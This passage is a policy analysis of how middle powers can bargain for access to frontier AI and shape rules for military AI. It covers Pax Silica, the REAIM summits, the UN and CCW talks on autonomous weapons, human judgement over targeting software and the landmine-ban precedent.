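Caffarra wants Europe to build its own "stack" (computing infrastructure and the models that run on it) and rejects the label "middle power" for Europe as demeaning. Building the stack would take time. European data centres would still need mostly American-designed chips, and many of the open-weight models that Caffarra relies on to show that Europe has a choice are Chinese. If the gap widened as in Chokepoint World, or Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, European armies would be independent but have worse tools. Some integration is probably unavoidable,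 but Caffarra's point about alternatives is still a good guide to how much to accept, because a ministry that can change models in a week is in a far stronger bargaining position than one that needs a year.

### Acting together

Brookings makes a more modest case for cooperation, arguing that middle powers can together preserve "meaningful technological agency", meaning a real choice between the United States and China. It sees industrial AI as their best opportunity. This kind of cooperation requires less of middle powers than threatening to stop supplies. They could begin by buying models jointly, agreeing on common contract terms and paying for shared computing power, none of which gives Washington an obvious reason to retaliate.

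Gideon Rachman doubts that middle powers can do much. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. As the illustration above shows, a country that relies on American troops, intelligence and aircraft has many reasons to accept a private exemption. Britain regained its access to unreleased models in October through its own lobbying, which was sensible for Britain but did nothing for anyone else. Newman's *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026) adds that private companies are writing the rules of the AI era. A coalition of governments might win a concession from Washington and still have to negotiate prices and permitted uses with Anthropic or OpenAI.

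Someone also has to organise the group, and Britain is an obvious candidate. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* lists the country's assets as technical talent, expertise in AI safety, a strong innovation sector, some infrastructure and diplomatic weight among middle powers. It proposes that the government's new AI taskforce, modelled on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, turn these into leverage. The aim is to give both Washington and the AI companies an interest in keeping Britain supplied, and to ensure that Britain can cope if they stop. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together.

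Britain already has testing partnerships with Canada and Norway, a place in AUKUS and access to Ukraine's training platform, so it could coordinate without creating a new institution. But its defence and intelligence ties with the United States are unusually close, so it would risk more than most by leading a confrontation. It also controls none of the main bottlenecks in chipmaking, and its AI talent gives it little leverage because researchers can move to California. Britain would be well suited to lead shared testing and cyber warnings, but a coalition that meant to threaten chip supplies would need the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to lead it.

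### Building a frontier model together

The most ambitious proposal is for middle powers to pool their money and build frontier models. Leicht estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed, who interviewed him. Leicht argues that once frontier AI becomes a basic input to the economy, countries without it will have little defence against a dominant power that wants their land, a base or a resource. The proposal is in tension with his case for integration, though a government could reasonably see a joint model as insurance in case integration fails.

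*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more optimistic, arguing that a group of "bridge powers" could produce frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up afterwards would probably take significantly more investment. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Most of the data for training frontier models is already public, and members could add their own specialised data.

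The figure of 87 overstates the available talent. It includes people born in France or Canada who now work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return. Money is a bigger obstacle. Leicht's estimate comes to $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies were expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. The comparison is rough because those companies do much besides training models, but it suggests that $500 billion would buy one serious competitor but not a lasting lead. That $500 billion is also more than double the EU's entire SAFE loan scheme.

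Guy Ward-Jackson of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, calls national frontier models a distraction for most governments because they would probably fall behind the leaders within months. He recommends open-source models as a way to use AI without depending on a supplier. His objection applies to countries acting alone, and a large coalition could keep up for longer. But it would still need American-designed chips to start, and Washington could refuse to license them, impose tariffs or restrict intelligence sharing. The members would have to be ready to use their supply-chain leverage just to start the project. If they were united enough to do that, they might get guaranteed access to American models for much less than $500 billion.

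### Pax Silica

The United States has its own plan, Pax Silica, for the supply chains that give middle powers their leverage. The plan covers semiconductors, critical raw materials, energy and AI technology, and its signatories hope to reduce their dependence on China, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026).

The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined the group in June 2026. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, also lists Argentina as a new signatory. At the same Washington summit, US officials committed $50 million in foreign assistance and announced Pax Pass, a platform to ease the movement of valuable AI supply-chain products between members. They also presented a declaration that favoured growth over restrictions on AI.

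In November the United States and nine partners signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. India was among them, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) says the declaration sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technologies and infrastructure, but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Nine partners is well under half the number of signatories Brookings had counted for Pax Silica as a whole in September.

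The money is also small. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times reports a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. The fund would buy roughly one of ASML's advanced lithography machines. Bureaucracy Times also questions how the United States will finance and oversee the fund and the project.

Supporters see membership as a way for allies to become more important to the United States. Leicht argues in *Forging a Pax Silica* that the old alliance was failing because the United States increasingly dominated the most innovative and strategic industries while its allies weakened. A group that gave each member an essential job could correct this, though he says neither the politics nor the policy is settled yet. Members can also discuss supply problems with American officials before Washington decides, which the NTIB has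 never offered in practice.

But joining Pax Silica can also reduce a country's leverage. A supplier's position is strong because buyers have no alternative, and one purpose of Pax Silica is to add sources of minerals and chip materials. If it succeeds, each member will be easier to replace. A country that has publicly promised to keep supply chains secure will also find it harder to threaten to interrupt them, and if it agrees to sell less to China, it loses an alternative customer. These are large concessions to make without a promise of access to AI models in return.

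The timing was unfortunate for the Europeans, because news of their joining came on 25 June, while the export controls on Anthropic's models were still in force. A country has the most bargaining power just before it signs, and the Netherlands had more to offer than any other new member. The Dutch may have raised the issue privately, and Washington lifted the controls five days after the news, but there is no public evidence that the Europeans' joining and the lifting of the controls were connected.

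Pax Silica is only a political promise, so its members can still take back anything they have given away. They can use the working groups to ask for something in exchange before the promises become more specific. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could offer to guarantee supplies of machines, materials and memory for as long as the United States guarantees named government agencies access to frontier models, with the same notice period on both sides. Australia and Canada could attach similar terms to new mines. Washington would give up little by agreeing if it had no intention of cutting its allies off, and its answer would help them judge which of Carnegie's scenarios to prepare for.

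## How middle powers shape rules for military AI

Middle powers started most of the international talks on military AI. The talks have produced several statements of principle but no binding rules, and in November 2026 Russia and the United States blocked the start of treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. Middle powers have more influence over the systems they buy, test and share, because they can set conditions on them without waiting for other governments to agree.

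### The three REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea founded REAIM as a forum for governments, companies, academics and campaigners. Each summit has ended with a non-binding text that governments can endorse. The endorsement figures below come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, Singapore, 2026) and Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. The descriptions of the first two texts follow Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

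| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Netherlands, with South Korea | South Korea, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore | Spain |
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| What endorsing states agreed | To make responsible development and use of military AI a priority | To principles on international law, human control and accountability | To more specific steps on national policy, testing and procurement |
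| Endorsements | More than 50 (RSIS) or about 60 (Horowitz and Kahn) | More than 60 | 35 at the close on 5 February, 40 by 26 February |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Fewer than half of the 85 states that attended in A Coruña endorsed the text. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) counts 39 endorsements, notes that Israel and Russia were also missing, and links the important absences to the text's greater detail. RSIS puts more weight on lost momentum, since the summit took place months late and during a US-European quarrel over Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn think governments unsure of their standing with Washington hesitated to sign something it might oppose.

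Fear of Washington cannot fully explain the drop, because two months earlier 167 states had voted for a UN resolution on military AI that the United States opposed. A vote for more talks commits a government to little, whereas a promise about testing and procurement gives critics a standard to judge it by. The level of detail therefore probably explains a good part of the drop.

The 2026 text also leaves out human control over nuclear weapons, which the Seoul text had included. RSIS finds this unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. In 2025 Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution demanding such control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record shows that France voted against it, as did Britain, which had co-hosted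 the Seoul summit a year earlier.

### The other talks on military AI

| Forum | Who leads it | Subject | How it decides | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM | Netherlands and South Korea | All military AI | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Fourth summit due in Nairobi in April 2027 |
| Political Declaration | United States | Military AI and autonomy | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Suspended by the United States |
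| UN General Assembly talks | Netherlands and South Korea | Mainly military AI other than autonomous weapons | Majority vote | First exchanges took place in June 2026 |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Its parties, in Geneva | Lethal autonomous weapons | Consensus | Work on an "instrument" until 2028 |

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit in 2023. More than 50 states endorsed it, promising measures that included legal reviews, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, testing throughout a system's life cycle and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration was more practical than the first REAIM text and had the backing of the world's leading military. The United States has since suspended its work on it, according to Just Security's *AI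 in the Military Domain* (2026). The endorsing states can still keep their promises, but they relied on American organisers for the meetings where they shared their experience.

At the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea have taken a slower route. Their first resolution, in 2024, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The second, in 2025, set up a three-day meeting in Geneva to discuss the resulting report (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*, 2026). The meeting's agenda included "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

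The United States voted for the first resolution and against the second. Its delegation said the second risked leading down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States then stayed away from the meeting on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but agreed only that more talks would be useful. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, while China supported a new UN process.

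Most states at the meeting wanted a permanent forum, and many favoured a working group open to every UN member. By late July, however, the sponsors had a timing problem. The General Assembly's disarmament committee would meet in October, but before committing to anything new, many governments wanted to know what the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would decide a month later about the future of their own talks.

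The convention restricts particular weapons, such as booby traps and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons dates from 2016. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes such a weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening. This description excludes software such as Maven, which US forces used to help find targets in Iran, because Maven recommends targets and people order the strikes. The Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch centre for international law, reports growing recognition at the June meeting that such decision-support systems need separate attention.

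### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before they met in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

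*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the closed talks. It relies partly on delegates' reports, and its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. The talks began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

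At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both that phrase and the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. both terms were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty. The result is a small advance on the expert group's previous task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The parties will now work on the instrument itself, but they have not settled whether it will be binding, and any party can still block it in 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

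The middle powers were also divided. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea were not among the seven countries that made the original proposal. Türkiye, which exports armed drones, had opposed a binding instrument during the expert group's work.

### How a middle power gets a norm adopted

Hosting a summit lets a government choose the subject, the guests and usually the first draft. The Netherlands left Russia out of REAIM after the invasion of Ukraine. Agreement was easier without Russia, but at the UN meeting in June Russia called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else. A host that wants its text to become a worldwide norm eventually has to take it to a forum where the excluded countries can speak.

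Countries can also influence rules less visibly, by drafting them. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the Geneva expert group from 2024 to 2026 and managed its "rolling text", a single draft revised between sessions. Delegations that disliked a sentence had to propose another, which is harder than rejecting a general idea. Acheson (2026) records in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that he also consulted countries outside the convention, international organisations and campaigners about changes to the draft. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Løvold considers the report heavily watered down, so the chair got agreement partly by accepting weaker wording.

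Regional consultations help widen support. Before the Seoul summit, the organisers held meetings in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and one online for Europe and North America. A government with no military AI programme may worry less about autonomous submarines than about an armed group buying drones, and it is more likely to endorse a text that covers its concern. Seoul received the most endorsements of the three summits, though the United States also still supported the process at the time.

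An expert commission can propose things that its sponsors could not propose themselves. The Netherlands set up the Global Commission on REAIM after the first summit, and the commission published its final report in September 2025. The A Coruña text generally reflects the commission's three guiding principles, on international law, systematic development and testing, and informed human decisions. According to RSIS, the text also includes two of the commission's five main recommendations, both of which states can carry out alone: tying military AI to ethics and law, and adopting national policies that guarantee human responsibility. It leaves out the three that needed a new treaty or institution: a binding agreement on nuclear decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

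Finally, sponsors from different regions make a proposal harder to dismiss as one bloc's project. The Netherlands said in 2025 that it had worked through a cross-regional core group and open consultations, according to a UN transcript. That approach won 167 votes for the resolution on military AI. It works best where the majority decides. The November proposal came from seven countries in Europe, Latin America and the Pacific, but one objection was enough to stop it.

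Vestner and Cleobury's *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context* predicted that the Seoul summit would spur other diplomatic processes. The prediction was right about the UN, where REAIM's two founders introduced their first resolution within months.

### Human judgement over the use of force

Nearly every text on military AI includes some version of the principle that people should exercise judgement over the use of force. The US Defense Department has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its policy since 2012, while campaigners and the Red Cross prefer "meaningful human control". Spain's foreign ministry uses both "appropriate" and "meaningful" in its short summary of the first two REAIM texts.

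The difference matters when a commander sends a drone into an area for an hour to attack any tank it finds. The commander has exercised judgement about the area, the time and the type of target, but nobody approves each attack. Under the American wording, this could be appropriate. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the Geneva report's references to human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. A government that wants stricter human control has to require it in its own decisions about each weapon.

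**Legal review.** Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Article 36 does not mention human judgement, but reviewers can require it indirectly. If a drone cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, reviewers can restrict it to attacking warships at sea or require an operator to confirm each target.

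AI makes weapons reviews harder in two ways. Reviewers have to decide when an update, or retraining in flight, has changed a weapon enough to need another review, and whether software that recommends targets counts as a weapon or method of warfare. If a government says it does not, a system like Maven can influence thousands of attacks without a weapons review.

Human approval means little if the person approves almost everything. Suppose a system recommends 240 targets during a 12-hour shift, 24 of them wrong, and one officer checks them all. The officer has three minutes for each and catches six of the mistakes, so 18 wrong targets are approved. With only 120 recommendations, 12 of them wrong, the officer would have six minutes for each and might catch nine mistakes, letting three through. These figures are invented, but an army could measure the real ones by planting known mistakes in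 an exercise. It could then limit recommendations per hour or set a minimum share of mistakes that its officers must catch.

The A Coruña text encourages testing and sound procurement, although one panel at the summit recommended shortening procurement to keep up with AI. Just Security calls the recommendation shortsighted because the slow stages include engineers' safety checks. The criticism is right about weapons and targeting software but less convincing for cyber defence, where delay is also a risk.

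**Purchase contracts.** A contract turns the principle into something a buyer can enforce. For targeting software, a defence ministry could require the supplier to:

- show the operator the evidence for each recommendation
- record who approved what, when, and with which version of the model
- give notice before changing the model, so that the ministry can repeat its tests
- let the operator cancel an attack for as long as the weapon can still receive a signal

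Limits that a supplier sets for itself, like Anthropic's on autonomous weapons, are less secure because the supplier can drop them.

In 2021 NATO's members agreed on six principles for using AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. Governability includes being able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the six requires a person to approve each attack. The principles are valuable to smaller members because the United States agreed to them and because NATO plans to create a certification standard. If NATO refused to connect uncertified targeting software to its networks, members would have a practical reason to comply.

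In coalition air operations, countries such as Australia and Britain have long posted "red card" officers to the shared headquarters, who can refuse to let their country's aircraft take part in an attack that would break national rules. The same arrangement could cover attacks planned with AI, provided the officer knows whether software recommended the target and how a person checked it. A country could attach similar conditions to equipment it supplies. For example, Australia might supply a payload for an American undersea drone only if a person authorises each strike, though the US Navy could then choose another supplier.

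### What other governments can verify

| Stage | What another government can check | What it usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Who endorsed it, and whether they published a national policy | Whether commanders follow the policy |
| Legal review | Whether the country has a review procedure | The findings on a particular weapon |
| Testing | The results, if it took part or can repeat the test | Tests that a country ran alone on secret data |
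| Purchase contract | The terms of a joint purchase | The terms of another country's secret purchase |
| Shared system | The software version, the records of approvals and the cancel function | What a partner does with a copy it can modify |
| An adversary's attack | Where the weapon struck, and sometimes its wreckage | Whether a person approved the target |

Partners can verify much because they have access to the same equipment. Two navies that use the same undersea drone could agree to let each other inspect their approval records after an exercise. They would need to protect the records from alteration and agree on how much secret mission data to remove before the inspection.

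Verifying an adversary's compliance is much harder. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight, so inspecting a drone in a warehouse may not show how it will behave in a war. Wreckage might contain a computer powerful enough to choose targets, but that would not prove the computer had chosen one.

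An agreement with Russia or China can still be worthwhile, but there are limits to what it can safely require. A government takes a serious risk if it gives up a useful weapon in return for a promise it cannot verify. It takes a much smaller risk by testing its own operators properly, because that is worth doing whatever the adversary does.

### Whether rules matter without the leading military powers

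The main objection is that middle powers are making rules only for themselves. China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not endorse the A Coruña text. These four include the countries with the most advanced military AI and some of those using it most in war. If the Netherlands and Kenya agree to test targeting software carefully, that does not protect anyone from a Russian drone or change how American forces use Maven.

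Supporters of REAIM reply that shared standards also affect coalition partners. The United States often needs its allies' bases, aircraft and intelligence, and each ally can decide how others may use what it contributes. Antipersonnel landmines provide a precedent. After Italy, Norway and Spain joined the 1997 treaty banning them, the United States removed its stocks from those countries. But Britain, Germany and Japan considered American mines on their territory outside their jurisdiction, so they did not require their removal. An ally's rules can affect American forces, but only if the ally is willing to apply them.

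Standards may also affect what suppliers build. A company that sells the same targeting software to five armies would rather build one record of approvals than five, and it may leave the feature in the version it sells to the United States, especially if the feature costs little. A customer that wants faster attacks could still ask for a version without the confirmation step, and the US Defense Department is a much larger customer than any middle power. According to Just Security, the department's January 2026 AI strategy aims to make US forces more "lethal and efficient".

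The replies are therefore persuasive for joint operations and common equipment, but they barely apply to what the leading powers do alone. The rules are also useful at home, because a Dutch or Korean commander needs to know what is lawful whether or not Russia has signed any agreement.

The November conference required consensus, which let any country block what it disliked. This kept Russia and the United States in the talks, but the 98 states that wanted binding rules left with a text that may never produce any. The result is a strong argument against requiring consensus in a new UN process, although Just Security suggested in July that doing so might get both countries to engage.

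### How far the landmine comparison holds

The landmine ban began with a similar failure. In 1996 the parties to the same convention tightened its rules on mines but could not agree to ban antipersonnel ones. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. Austria wrote the first draft and Norway hosted the final negotiations. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, without China, Russia or the United States.

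The Mine Ban Treaty changed behaviour well beyond its members. Most of the roughly 50 countries that had made antipersonnel mines stopped, and legal trade nearly ended. Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. American forces hardly used such mines after 1991, though in November 2024 Washington approved sending some to Ukraine. Russia has laid large numbers of antipersonnel mines there.

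The political side of the comparison holds fairly well. A majority again wants binding rules, consensus has again blocked them, and supporters can again take the matter elsewhere. Løvold says states that are serious about AI weapons will now have to do that. The General Assembly is one possibility. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the talks on autonomous weapons had already spread from Geneva to New York in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported an Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But supporting such a resolution does not commit a government to a treaty that the United States rejects. Canada and Norway, both close American allies, were among the leaders in 1997, while close allies with large defence programmes have been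 less prominent this time.

The comparison is much weaker for the technology itself. A mine is an object that inspectors can count and treaty members can destroy, whereas autonomy may be a software setting in a drone that armies also use for reconnaissance. Many generals also thought they could do without antipersonnel mines, and the harm to civilians was already visible in dozens of countries. Armies expect military AI to become more useful, and Ukraine already relies on it against Russian jamming. Few governments facing Russia would give up that capability.

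Even the landmine ban, which began without the great powers, has lost ground for this reason. It lasted well while its members felt safe, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian invasion.

A narrow treaty would fit the landmine precedent best. The Red Cross has argued since 2021 for banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Such a treaty would still allow missile defence and anti-tank drones, so an army would give up less by joining. Verification would still be difficult, but governments could at least refuse to buy, sell or host weapons advertised for the banned use. The landmine precedent offers very little support for a general treaty on military AI, since no earlier agreement has regulated anything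 as varied as targeting software, logistics and cyber defence together.

### The case for practical exchange

Michael Horowitz, a former US official, and Lauren Kahn argue that diplomats and armed forces have increasingly different priorities. Diplomats concentrate on risks and restrictions, while armed forces mostly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to use REAIM for this kind of learning and to take over some of the training and advice that the Political Declaration used to provide. They would always invite China and the United States but would not worry much about whether either took part. RSIS also thinks the next summit may need to move away from outcome documents and concentrate on putting safeguards into practice.

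This is a sensible use of a forum that has already produced three sets of principles. Countries can compare testing methods without agreeing on what "meaningful" means, and no government can veto what two others teach each other. Britain and Canada already do something similar in civilian testing of advanced models. Since June 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research has also had a permanent centre in Geneva for research, dialogue and training on AI and security.

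Armed forces need a purpose when they exchange experience with military AI. If they share only what works, they may teach one another to attack faster. A discussion can easily go that way, as the panel in A Coruña that favoured quicker procurement shows. The principle of human judgement gives them something specific to test, including how often their officers approve a wrong target.

At the Nairobi summit in April 2027, Kenya could have officers from each delegation review the same set of invented targets at several speeds, to test how many planted mistakes they catch. The exercise would need no secret data or export licence, and the United States could take part without endorsing anything. If the delegations published the results, the Australian or South Korean defence ministry could use them to decide how many targets per hour its next contract should allow.
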